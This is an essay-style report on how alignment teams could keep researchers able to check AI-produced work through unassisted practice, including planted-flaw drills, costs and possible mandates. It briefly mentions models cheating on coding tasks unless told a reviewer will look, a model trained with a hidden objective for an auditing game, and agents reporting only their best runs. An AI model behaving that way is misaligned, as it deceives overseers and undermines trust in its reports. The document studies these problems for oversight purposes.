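MATS allows AI for some tasks, and the coding test that the later applicant took came with an AI copilot. Neel Nanda mentors MATS fellows and runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he "strongly" recommends using language models for a research task of 12 to 20 hours, because he wants to know how well people will do as researchers with the tools they would use on the job. This is a sensible way to choose a colleague, but it doesn't show which of the tool's mistakes the person could catch.

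ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London, teaches the engineering side of alignment research. Participants program in pairs, build a version of the language model GPT-2 and replicate a paper. Its call for applicants for autumn 2026 contains no rule on AI use, and lists using GPT-3 and GPT-4 "to streamline your learning" among its topics. According to ARENA's report on the previous cohort, coding with AI agents was among the most frequent requests when the organisers asked participants what else they would like to learn.

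Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells candidates to do take-home assessments and live interviews without AI unless the company says otherwise. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that there can be up to five rounds of interviews and tests. Someone who passes them has done a fair amount of unaided work, but the rules cover only hiring and don't show whether any team sets aside AI-free time for its current employees.

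A rule for open-source projects at the University of California, Santa Cruz, comes closer to a continuing duty. UCSC OSPO's *General AI Use Policy for Contributions to OSRE Affiliated Projects* lets contributors use AI, but they must be able to explain how they made everything they submit, defend its correctness and modify it, all without AI. A laboratory could readily adopt this rule for research code. It would not require anyone to practise, but it would give people who could not answer a colleague's questions a good reason to do so.

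### What counts as unassisted?

A ban on "AI" is too vague to follow, because AI is built into search engines, editors and note-taking software. Existing rules differ on what they prohibit. OffSec, which runs exams for security testers, bans chatbots and Copilot from nearly all of them but does not require candidates to disable Google's AI summaries. BYU's *AI Policy*, for a university networking course, permits AI autocomplete and debugging advice as long as students write all the final code themselves. *System Configuration*, the instructions for another programming course, requires students to turn off every AI feature in their editor, including AI autocomplete.

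The most useful distinction is in Grinnell College's *AI Programming Assistants*. Older coding tools help programmers remember details, such as the name of a procedure and the types of its parameters, while the design stays with the programmer. The instructor worries that newer tools take over the design too. For alignment research, this suggests allowing tools that look things up or carry out instructions, and excluding tools that make the judgement the person is there to practise:

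| Tool | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, textbooks and papers | Yes | Recalling syntax is not the skill at stake |
| Web search | Yes, without the AI summary | The summary may answer the exact question |
| Autocomplete for names and types | Yes | It saves typing and memory |
| AI that suggests whole lines | No | It often decides the next step |
| Chatbots and coding agents | No | They can do the whole task |
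| Debuggers, tests and statistics software | Yes | The person still chooses what to run |
| The model under study | Yes, as a subject | There is no experiment without it |

The last row describes a complication that pilots and surgeons don't have. An alignment researcher may spend the whole session sending questions to a language model, since its answers are the data, but asking the same model what the answers mean would be assistance. Many experiments also use a second model to grade thousands of answers. That seems acceptable if the grader is part of the experiment's design and the researcher reads a sample of its grades, but not if the exercise is meant for practicing reading raw data.

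BYU's rule would be too loose here, because a researcher who gets debugging advice from a chatbot and then types the fix has skipped the diagnosis. OffSec's tolerance of search summaries makes sense for an exam that people take on their own computers, but a laboratory can set up an editor profile and a search page with the AI features off. People will still occasionally see an AI answer by accident, and they can note it down.

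### Five formats and how often to try them

The formats cover the skills that matter most for checking AI work. No study shows how often researchers should use any of them, so the frequencies below are only starting points.

| Format | Materials | Skill | Starting frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design before AI | A question the team already plans to study | Framing hypotheses, choosing controls | Every major experiment |
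| Core method from scratch | A small model and a set of tests | Writing and reading the code that decides a result | Quarterly, more often for newcomers |
| Planted flaws | Reports with code, data and an answer key | Checking finished work | Monthly |
| Replication by hand | One AI-produced result and its description | Reading raw data, judging statistics | Quarterly |
| Broken training run | A small run with a hidden fault | Debugging | Every two months, on a random day |

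Teams can adjust the gaps between sessions. If someone's first attempt after a gap is as good as their last attempt before it, the next gap can be longer. The CPR researchers set personal schedules for nursing students this way, although a research exercise gives a much noisier score than a manikin does.

### Writing down the design before asking AI

Before opening a chatbot, the researcher writes one page about the planned experiment, covering the hypothesis, what result would count against it, which controls to run and why, and a predicted range for each main number.

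Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model cheats less on coding tasks if its instructions mention that someone will review the work. The researcher might predict that cheating will fall from 30% of tasks to between 10% and 20%. One control would be to replace the mention of a reviewer with an equally long message about something else. If cheating falls just as much with that message, the mention of a reviewer was not the cause.

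The researcher then asks an AI for its own design and compares the two. The AI's design may well be better, given how efficiently Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments in TasteVal, so the comparison is useful feedback, but only if the researcher has already committed to a design.

Researchers get more feedback when the results arrive. If they predict ranges that they are 80% sure of, about eight in ten results should fall inside. A researcher for whom only five in ten do, over many predictions, is overconfident. Nanda argues that research taste takes a long time to learn because the feedback is poor, and writing down predictions is an easy way to get more feedback.

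The evidence for this format comes from the experiments on attempt-first and hint-only AI use, which mostly involved learners. A team could avoid relying on self-control by setting its coding agent not to start work on a project until someone has saved the page.

### Building a core method from scratch

A core method is one that a team's conclusions depend on. One example is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect something in a model's internal activity, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. A basic version takes a few dozen lines of code.

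The researcher writes the code for a probe from a description, using a small model and ordinary numerical libraries, and runs it against prepared tests. The researcher then compares it with the AI-written version the team uses. The comparison may show, for instance, that the AI's code tested the probe on some of its training examples, which would make the probe look better than it is. Working from a description matters because the programmers in the Trio trial who retyped the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it.

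ARENA's course is already a large collection of such exercises, and people like them. One participant said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours". Participants' average confidence that they could build a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10. But ARENA did not test whether they could, a weakness shared by many of the surgical courses.

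*How ARENA course material gets made*, a guide to turning research papers into exercises, advises against starting from scratch. A laboratory team that has replicated a paper can delete the important parts of the code and have the next person fill them in.

The evidence for this format comes from the Trio trial and Kessel and Wickens's steering experiment. Both involved people learning something new, so the format is easier to justify for newcomers than for experienced engineers.

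### Finding planted flaws

In a planted-flaw exercise, a facilitator takes a finished experiment report, with its code and data, and inserts errors. The best errors are ones AI agents have really made, such as repeating a run and reporting only the best score, or drawing a broad conclusion from hand-picked examples. The reviewer has a fixed time to find them without AI and must say what is wrong and why it matters, so "the statistics look odd" does not count. The facilitator then goes through the answer key, spending most of the time on what the reviewer missed.

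Airport security staff practice on the job with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The nearest precedent in alignment is an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. The game tested auditing methods more than the auditors' own skill, but it shows that people can plant a realistic problem in a model and score the search for it.

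A study of medical peer review is less encouraging. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent three papers, each with nine major planted errors, to 607 BMJ reviewers. On average, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine errors in the first paper, and short training packages made only a slight difference. Repeated practice with an answer key might work better than a short course, but this result is a good reason to test the format before relying on it.

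Reviewers will also search harder when they know a report contains errors, so some reports should have no planted flaws. With the team's consent, the facilitator could occasionally plant a flaw in a report under ordinary review, keeping a record so that the flaw is removed before anyone relies on the report.

### One planted-flaw session in numbers

Suppose a facilitator prepares four reports, each divided into ten parts, such as the hypothesis, the main control and the scoring code. Half of the 40 parts contain one planted flaw and the other half are sound. Two researchers review all four reports:

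| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Sound parts wrongly flagged | 3 of 20 (15%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Flags that were right | 12 of 15 (80%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 45 points | 20 points |

B caught more flaws but also flagged most of the sound parts. B looks better if the facilitator counts only the flaws caught, even though someone who flagged everything would catch all 20 without any skill. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate corrects for this, because flagging everything then scores zero.

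False alarms matter even more in real work, where flaws are presumably rarer. If one part in 20 were flawed, 400 parts would contain 20 flaws. A would catch 12 of them and raise 57 false alarms, so about one in six of A's flags would be right. B would catch 16 and raise 228 false alarms, so only about one in 15 of B's flags would be right, and colleagues would soon start ignoring them.

A single session is also very noisy. Catching 12 of 20 flaws gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81% for the true hit rate, and B's 16 of 20 gives 56% to 94%. Even the 25-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. These calculations treat each flaw as an independent trial, but a reviewer who misunderstands an experiment may miss several flaws in the same report, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

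Four such sessions would narrow A's interval to roughly 48% to 71%. For an 80% chance of detecting one person's rise from 60% to 75%, a laboratory would need to test them on about 150 flaws before the practice and 150 after, or seven to eight sessions each time. These scores are useful for averaging over a group and for finding kinds of flaw that nearly everyone misses, but using them to rank staff would be a mistake.

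### Replicating an AI result by hand

A researcher might want to replicate work like Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, in which Claude autonomously trained models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. A full replication could take weeks, so the researcher picks one result they can check in a day or two, such as a single model's score on one benchmark before and after the training.

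The researcher writes new code from the written description, without looking at the original program, and decides in advance how close a result must be to count as agreement. If the benchmark has 200 questions and the reported score is 80%, chance alone could move a new score by five or six points either way, so a result of 77% would be no reason to doubt the reported score.

The researcher also reads perhaps 50 answers the model gave before training and 50 it gave after, shuffled together and unlabeled. If the researcher cannot tell which are which, the training may have taught the model little beyond the quirks of the benchmark.

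At the end, the researcher opens the original code and explains any mismatch. The mistake will often be in the new code, and finding it is part of the practice. A colleague can then ask the Santa Cruz questions: how did you do this, why is it correct, and what would you change if an assumption were false?

No trial cited in this report shows that replication makes people better at checking. The case for replication is based on the failures it could expose, such as one in Kirgis's experiments where an agent's script faithfully reproduced a badly designed study. But even if the researcher learns nothing, the laboratory gets an independent check of a real result.

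### Diagnosing a broken training run without warning

A training run adjusts a model to fit a set of examples. Some faults stop the run, but others let it finish and produce a normal-looking score. For example, test questions may have leaked into the training data, or a conversion error may have swapped some labels.

The facilitator puts one such fault into a run small enough to repeat in minutes. On a random day within a two-month window, the researcher receives the code, the logs and at most a vague complaint, such as "this score seems high". The researcher first writes down observations without interpreting them, as the KLM pilots learned to do, then lists possible causes and chooses the quickest test to tell them apart. After an hour, the facilitator reveals the fault and immediately gives the researcher a second run with different details. Some runs should have nothing wrong with them,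 so researchers also learn when to stop looking.

This closely follows the varied-practice experiment with pilots, but here the surprise lets researchers practice noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out, rather than reacting quickly. A scheduled drill called "data leakage exercise" would reveal the problem in advance.

Varied practice did not clearly help the pilots with an unrelated fault, so a laboratory should rotate through the main ways model training can go wrong and keep adding faults from its own projects.

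### A trial of the whole routine

A crossover trial, in which every participant tries both conditions in a different order, could show whether this routine makes researchers better at checking AI work:

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Unassisted routine | Checking AI work with AI |
| Group 2 | Checking AI work with AI | Unassisted routine |

Participants would be randomly assigned to the two groups. Everyone would take a test at the start, after three months and after six. Both groups would spend the same number of hours on their sessions. Otherwise, the group following the routine might score higher only because it had more time to think about errors.

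For the test, people who had not seen the practice materials would plant flaws in AI-written reports, including kinds of flaw that nobody had practised finding. Researchers would review half of the reports without AI and half with an AI checker. The second half matters more to a laboratory because its researchers normally work with AI. The most informative figure would be how many flaws the researchers caught that the AI checker had missed. If the routine improved only their unassisted reviews, it would have preserved a skill without making the laboratory's results safer.

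Some participants will use AI when they shouldn't, as programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, asks authors to disclose their use of language models and lists common research subtasks to guide them. A similar list would let participants log what help they had with the hypothesis, the code or the analysis. The main comparison should still include everyone in their original group, because otherwise the trial would measure the routine only among people disciplined enough to follow it.

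The number of participants needed depends on how much researchers differ. If their true hit rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and each test contains 20 flaws, each group would need about 54 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement after three months. Adjusting for scores on the first test would reduce this to about 31. An ARENA cohort of around 30 people is too small, but a MATS cohort of 120 could be large enough for the first half of the trial. That half would also roughly fit within the fellowship's 10 to 12 weeks. However, many fellows are newcomers, so the result would mainly concern never-skilling. A trial of deskilling would need experienced researchers, probably from several laboratories.

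Crossover trials work best for treatments that wear off, such as a drug that leaves the body within days. A skill may last for months, so Group 1 would keep some of the benefit while in the comparison condition. The main result should therefore be the difference between the groups at three months, before anyone switches.

The second half can then measure how fast the skill fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Group 1's hit rate minus false-alarm rate is 0.60 at three months and 0.54 at six. The formula for practice intervals then gives a τ of 3 ÷ ln(0.60/0.54), or about 28 months. To stay above 0.50, the laboratory's researchers would need to practise again after about five months. The estimate would be rough, and repeated testing would itself provide some practice, but it would give laboratories a measured starting point for how often to repeat the routine.

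## What does unassisted practice cost, and who could require it?

Researchers who spend a tenth of their time working without AI lose at most a tenth of their output, and possibly only half that. Most laboratories could tolerate that loss. Incentives are a harder problem, because many employers now reward people for using AI, and a laboratory that practises without it while its rivals do not will fall slightly behind. A laboratory can choose to set aside the time, but only a regulator could require all its rivals in the same country to do the same.

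### What a tenth of working time costs

Suppose that a researcher produces one unit of work per hour without AI and k units with it. If a share s of the researcher's hours is unassisted, average output falls from k to (1 − s) × k + s. As a share of normal output, the loss is:

s × (1 − 1/k)

| AI multiplies output by | Loss if 5% of time is unassisted | Loss if 10% is unassisted | Loss if 20% is unassisted |
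|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 13 | 4.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% |

However good AI gets, the loss cannot exceed the share of time spent practising, because the researcher still has AI for the rest.

A realistic k can be taken from METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April. The median worker said AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. Value is the better measure here because speed includes time saved on work the project hardly needed, such as an elaborate dashboard that AI might build in minutes.

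Models have improved since then, so k may now be higher. But the reported gains may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people have judged such gains in the past, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

A separate analysis by METR (2026) estimated that a coding agent sped up seven of its technical staff by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the true speedup. The output lost to practice depends little on which estimate is right. If staff spend a tenth of their working time practicing unassisted, raising the speedup k from 2 to 13 increases the loss by only about four percentage points.

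### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds only if people do useful work while they practise. They do when they design a real experiment or replicate a real result, but a planted-flaw exercise produces nothing the laboratory can use, so the laboratory loses the full hour of work whatever k is.

The five formats in the previous section show the difference. Suppose that each year a researcher spends 24 hours on designs, 48 on replications, 32 on building core methods, 36 on planted flaws and 12 on broken training runs. That is 152 hours, or about 8% of a working year of 240 eight-hour days. If k is 2, the 72 hours of designs and replications lose half their normal output and the other 80 hours lose all of it, for a total loss of about 6% of the year's output. The durations are guesses, and they leave out the facilitator's time, which could be large because someone has to invent and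 plant the flaws.

Agents that keep running during practice would reduce the loss. Suppose a researcher with a k of 5 starts some runs before a session, and these produce two units of work per hour of practice. Each hour of useful unassisted work then comes with a total output of three units instead of one, and the loss from practising 10% of the time falls from 8% to 4%. The true saving would be smaller because someone still has to review what the agents did.

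Losing a day to practice may, however, be far more disruptive in the week before a company decides whether to release a model than in a quiet month. Teams can schedule practice around deadlines, but a team that always has a deadline will never practise.

The biggest omission is the value of the errors that people catch. A group of 20 researchers that loses 6% of its output loses the work of 1.2 researchers. If an unnoticed error typically wastes four months of one person's work, the group would have to catch about four more errors a year to make up for that loss. An error that made a dangerous model look safe could do far more harm than four months of wasted work, but nobody has measured how many more errors people would catch if they practiced.

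### Pressure to use AI

Many employers now push workers to use AI. *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the consulting firm began monitoring some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and told them that promotion to leadership required "regular adoption". KPMG assesses AI use in annual reviews. Ring, Amazon's home-security business, asks everyone applying for promotion to explain how they use AI, and Meta made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation for 2026.

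Engineers at large technology companies face similar scoring. According to Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI* (2026), Google considers AI use in some software engineers' reviews, and managers at Amazon Web Services have dashboards of each engineer's use. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) notes that some employers set quotas for hours on AI platforms or for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. An employee with such a quota who spent a day working without AI would produce somewhat less and also look worse on the dashboard.

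This pressure may have started to ease. In August 2026 the human-resources association SHRM reported that Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, had stopped treating AI use as a performance measure in its own right. Accenture had asked its staff to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails because the bills were rising fast. None of these examples concerns alignment teams in particular. A laboratory that wants its researchers to practise without AI should still check that it isn't marking them down for doing so.

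Even without pressure from an employer, many people don't want to work without AI. METR found this while trying to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 developers 246 real tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had cut their time by 20%. That puts k at about 0.84, so unassisted practice would have saved time. The result is mainly of historical interest, because the tools are nearly two years old.

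A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the data.

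A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them and let them choose their own tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Another participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing.

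A laboratory that lets researchers choose what to do by hand should therefore expect them to choose the tasks AI helps with least. Assigning the exercises avoids this problem. It also doesn't rely on self-control, which the chess players lacked when they kept asking for tips they knew would hold them back.

### Firms that see the problem but have no plan

More executives have noticed the risk of skill loss than have acted on it. Goel, Martin and Kaffe surveyed 70 senior executives for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (2026). Half saw deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Yet only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to address it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

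These are impressions from a small group, and nobody tested the employees' skills. BCG also sells advice on such problems. But executives have little reason to exaggerate their own lack of a plan, so that part of the result is fairly credible.

A few companies do set aside time for work without AI. An Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, across all business and support functions. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day hackathon without AI, which takes a little over 1% of a working year. At Shell, junior staff have to frame a problem and produce a first analysis themselves before using AI to refine it. Goel and colleagues report that this has led to better questions and faster progress towards independent work, but they give no measurements.

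David Martin, one of the BCG authors, has since suggested a week without AI every quarter, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). That is about 8% of working time, much the same as the routine estimated above. Shorter, more frequent sessions would probably be better, since people generally retain more from practice that is spread out, but a full week would show them how much they have come to depend on the tools.

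AI may already save workers enough time for unassisted practice. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a separate survey, covered 11,749 people in 14 markets. An article about it, *AI saves workers a day a week* (2026), reports that 42% of the non-managers who regularly use AI save more than a day a week, and that 66% get no guidance on what to do with the time. A 10% practice routine would take half a day a week. In a laboratory, though, practice would probably still take time that researchers would otherwise spend on more experiments.

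### Why a laboratory might not practise alone

Suppose that two laboratories are each working on a project that takes 50 weeks, and that practice costs 6% of output:

| | Rival practises | Rival does not practise |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory practises** | Both finish in about 53 weeks | Laboratory finishes three weeks after its rival |
| **Laboratory does not practise** | Laboratory finishes three weeks before its rival | Both finish in 50 weeks |

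If finishing first matters enough, each laboratory does better by skipping practice, whatever the other does. Both might still prefer the top-left outcome, where neither falls behind and both get better at catching errors. A rule that applied to both could produce that outcome. The same logic applies to two researchers competing for one promotion.

A common rule requiring unassisted practice is needed only if laboratories don't benefit enough to require it themselves. A laboratory gains from catching a bug that wastes its own computing budget, even if no rival does the same. But when an error hides a dangerous flaw in a model, the harm may fall mostly on people outside the company. The argument for a common rule is therefore strongest for research that informs decisions about releasing models.

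AI companies already describe their situation in these terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". In September, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look careful about safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed.

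Competition for recruits can also help. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and recruits join because of it, rival companies become much more interested in that practice. This could work for protected practice time, since some Anthropic engineers worry about losing their skills and might value an employer that helps maintain them. However, Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and recruits would have to care enough about practice to turn down other offers.

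A common rule would also burden some teams more than others. Teams that get the most from AI would lose the most output, though the share they lost would never exceed the share of time they spent practising. Laboratories in other countries might not have to follow the rule.

### How nuclear plants pay for it

US nuclear power offers an example of a binding requirement. Under section 55.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, every licensed reactor operator must complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, then promptly start another. Operators must pass a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test. If they don't, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may require more training before they return to licensed work.

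The regulation requires operators to practise certain tasks every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling the water supply by hand and dealing with a loss of coolant. They must practise for other events, including the failure of an automatic control system, every two years. They can do much of this on a simulator. With the NRC's approval, a plant may replace this list with its own programme, based on an analysis of what the job requires.

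To stay active, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning. Operators therefore face both a test and a continuing practice requirement, whereas US surgical trainees have a minimum number of operations that ends with their training.

The system has lasted for decades. The NRC added requirements for training and testing on simulators in 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994), and the newer reactor rules in Part 53, also in the eCFR, keep the 24-month limit. The NRC's *Oversight Program* describes inspections of each plant's programme, generally every other year.

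The regulation does not specify how plants should find the time. One way is to employ more crews than the shifts need and schedule regular training weeks for each. With six crews, for example, five could run the plant while the sixth trained. Each crew would train one week in six, or about 17% of its time, and the plant would pay for 20% more operators than its shifts require. The training share would be about twice that in the alignment routine, although the training weeks would also have to cover lectures and exams.

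Nuclear companies can bear this more easily than a laboratory could. A reactor generates as much electricity while one crew trains in the simulator, so the cost is mainly wages, and every other US reactor must meet the same standard. A laboratory could copy the roster by hiring more people than its projects need. A team of 50 that loses 6% of its output would need about three more researchers to replace it, if it could find them.

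### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has recently accepted a different kind of delay. In his second essay, Amodei announced that the company would hold back each new frontier model from capabilities research for 14 days after training it, which he called an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 30 November). He also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would apply to other companies too.

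Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, since even over six generations of models they would add up to only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do, and argues that a company at risk of causing a catastrophe should delay regardless.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are more positive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland also sees value in simply practising this way of slowing down.

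The wait suggests how much delay a leading company will accept alone, and how much more it would accept if everyone had to, although it isn't unassisted practice because Anthropic's researchers can go on using older models. A 6% loss of output adds up to about three weeks a year, so an alignment team would lose more work to practice in a year than capabilities researchers lose to one 14-day wait. The wait could also be a good time to practise, since researchers could spend part of it reading the new model's transcripts by hand.

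### Who could require practice in alignment research?

| Body | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Protect the time, and let only people in practice approve safety results | Can drop the rule when a deadline approaches |
| Funders | Make practice a condition of a grant, and pay for it | Have no hold over research that companies fund themselves |
| Fellowships | Build practice into the programme | Reach mostly newcomers, for a few months |
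| Journals and conferences | Ask authors to explain and defend their methods without AI | See only finished work that people choose to submit |
| Outside assessors | Test a team with planted flaws and publish the result | Usually depend on the laboratory for access |
| Regulators | Bind every company in the country | Act slowly, and may lock in a poor rule |

Laboratories are the natural place to start because they control people's time and can change a routine that isn't working. Funders can do most for academic and non-profit groups. If four researchers on a grant each spent 8% of their time practising, the grant would need to cover about a third of another salary to replace that time. Fellowships such as MATS are best placed to prevent never-skilling, since their fellows are often still learning to run experiments.

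Journals and conferences have the least influence, because a company's internal safety assessment may never become a paper. A conference could still hold a short oral exam for a sample of accepted papers, like the oral exams some universities have brought back.

Outside assessors could make a laboratory's promise more credible. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and says Anthropic has already begun working with some. These evaluators could plant flaws in reports and see whether the people who normally approve safety results find them, so they wouldn't have to count anyone's hours of practice. Testing eight reviewers on 20 flaws each would be roughly enough to detect a 15-percentage-point change from one year to the next in the share of flaws the team finds.

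A regulator could later turn this into law on the nuclear model. Each laboratory would design its own programme, and the regulator would approve and inspect it. That would be more flexible than requiring a fixed number of hours. But the NRC knows fairly precisely what a reactor operator must be able to do, and nobody has yet written an equivalent evidence-based list for alignment researchers.

### The case against a mandate

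The most serious objection is urgency. If the decisive years for AI safety are the next two or three, 6% of alignment research is a lot to give up for skills that may fade slowly anyway. AI checkers may also improve faster than people forget. And a rule that covered only alignment researchers would slow safety work while capabilities research continued at full speed, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's 14-day wait does. These are good reasons to keep the routine small and to hire people to replace the lost time. They are weaker reasons against requiring practice for the few people who approve the most important safety results, because a mistake there could make the rest of the work misleading.

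People could also meet a practice requirement without doing useful practice. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company halved the target, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) points to a similar mistake at Amazon.

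These employers wanted more AI use, but a quota of unassisted hours would encourage the same behaviour. A busy researcher could count an afternoon of tidying files by hand towards the quota. The FAA advises airlines against hand-flying quotas partly because nobody has the evidence to set one, and there is even less evidence for alignment research. Test scores are harder to fake than hours, provided that the flaws stay secret and reviewers lose marks for false alarms.

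Critics can also argue that the time has better uses. In a team of 50, the lost 6% equals three full-time researchers, who could instead spend the year auditing other people's experiments. They would probably catch more errors than 50 colleagues doing occasional drills, but they would depend on those colleagues to bring them anything suspicious. A laboratory could compare the two by giving some teams a share of an auditor's time and others the same number of hours for practice, then counting the serious errors caught under each approach.
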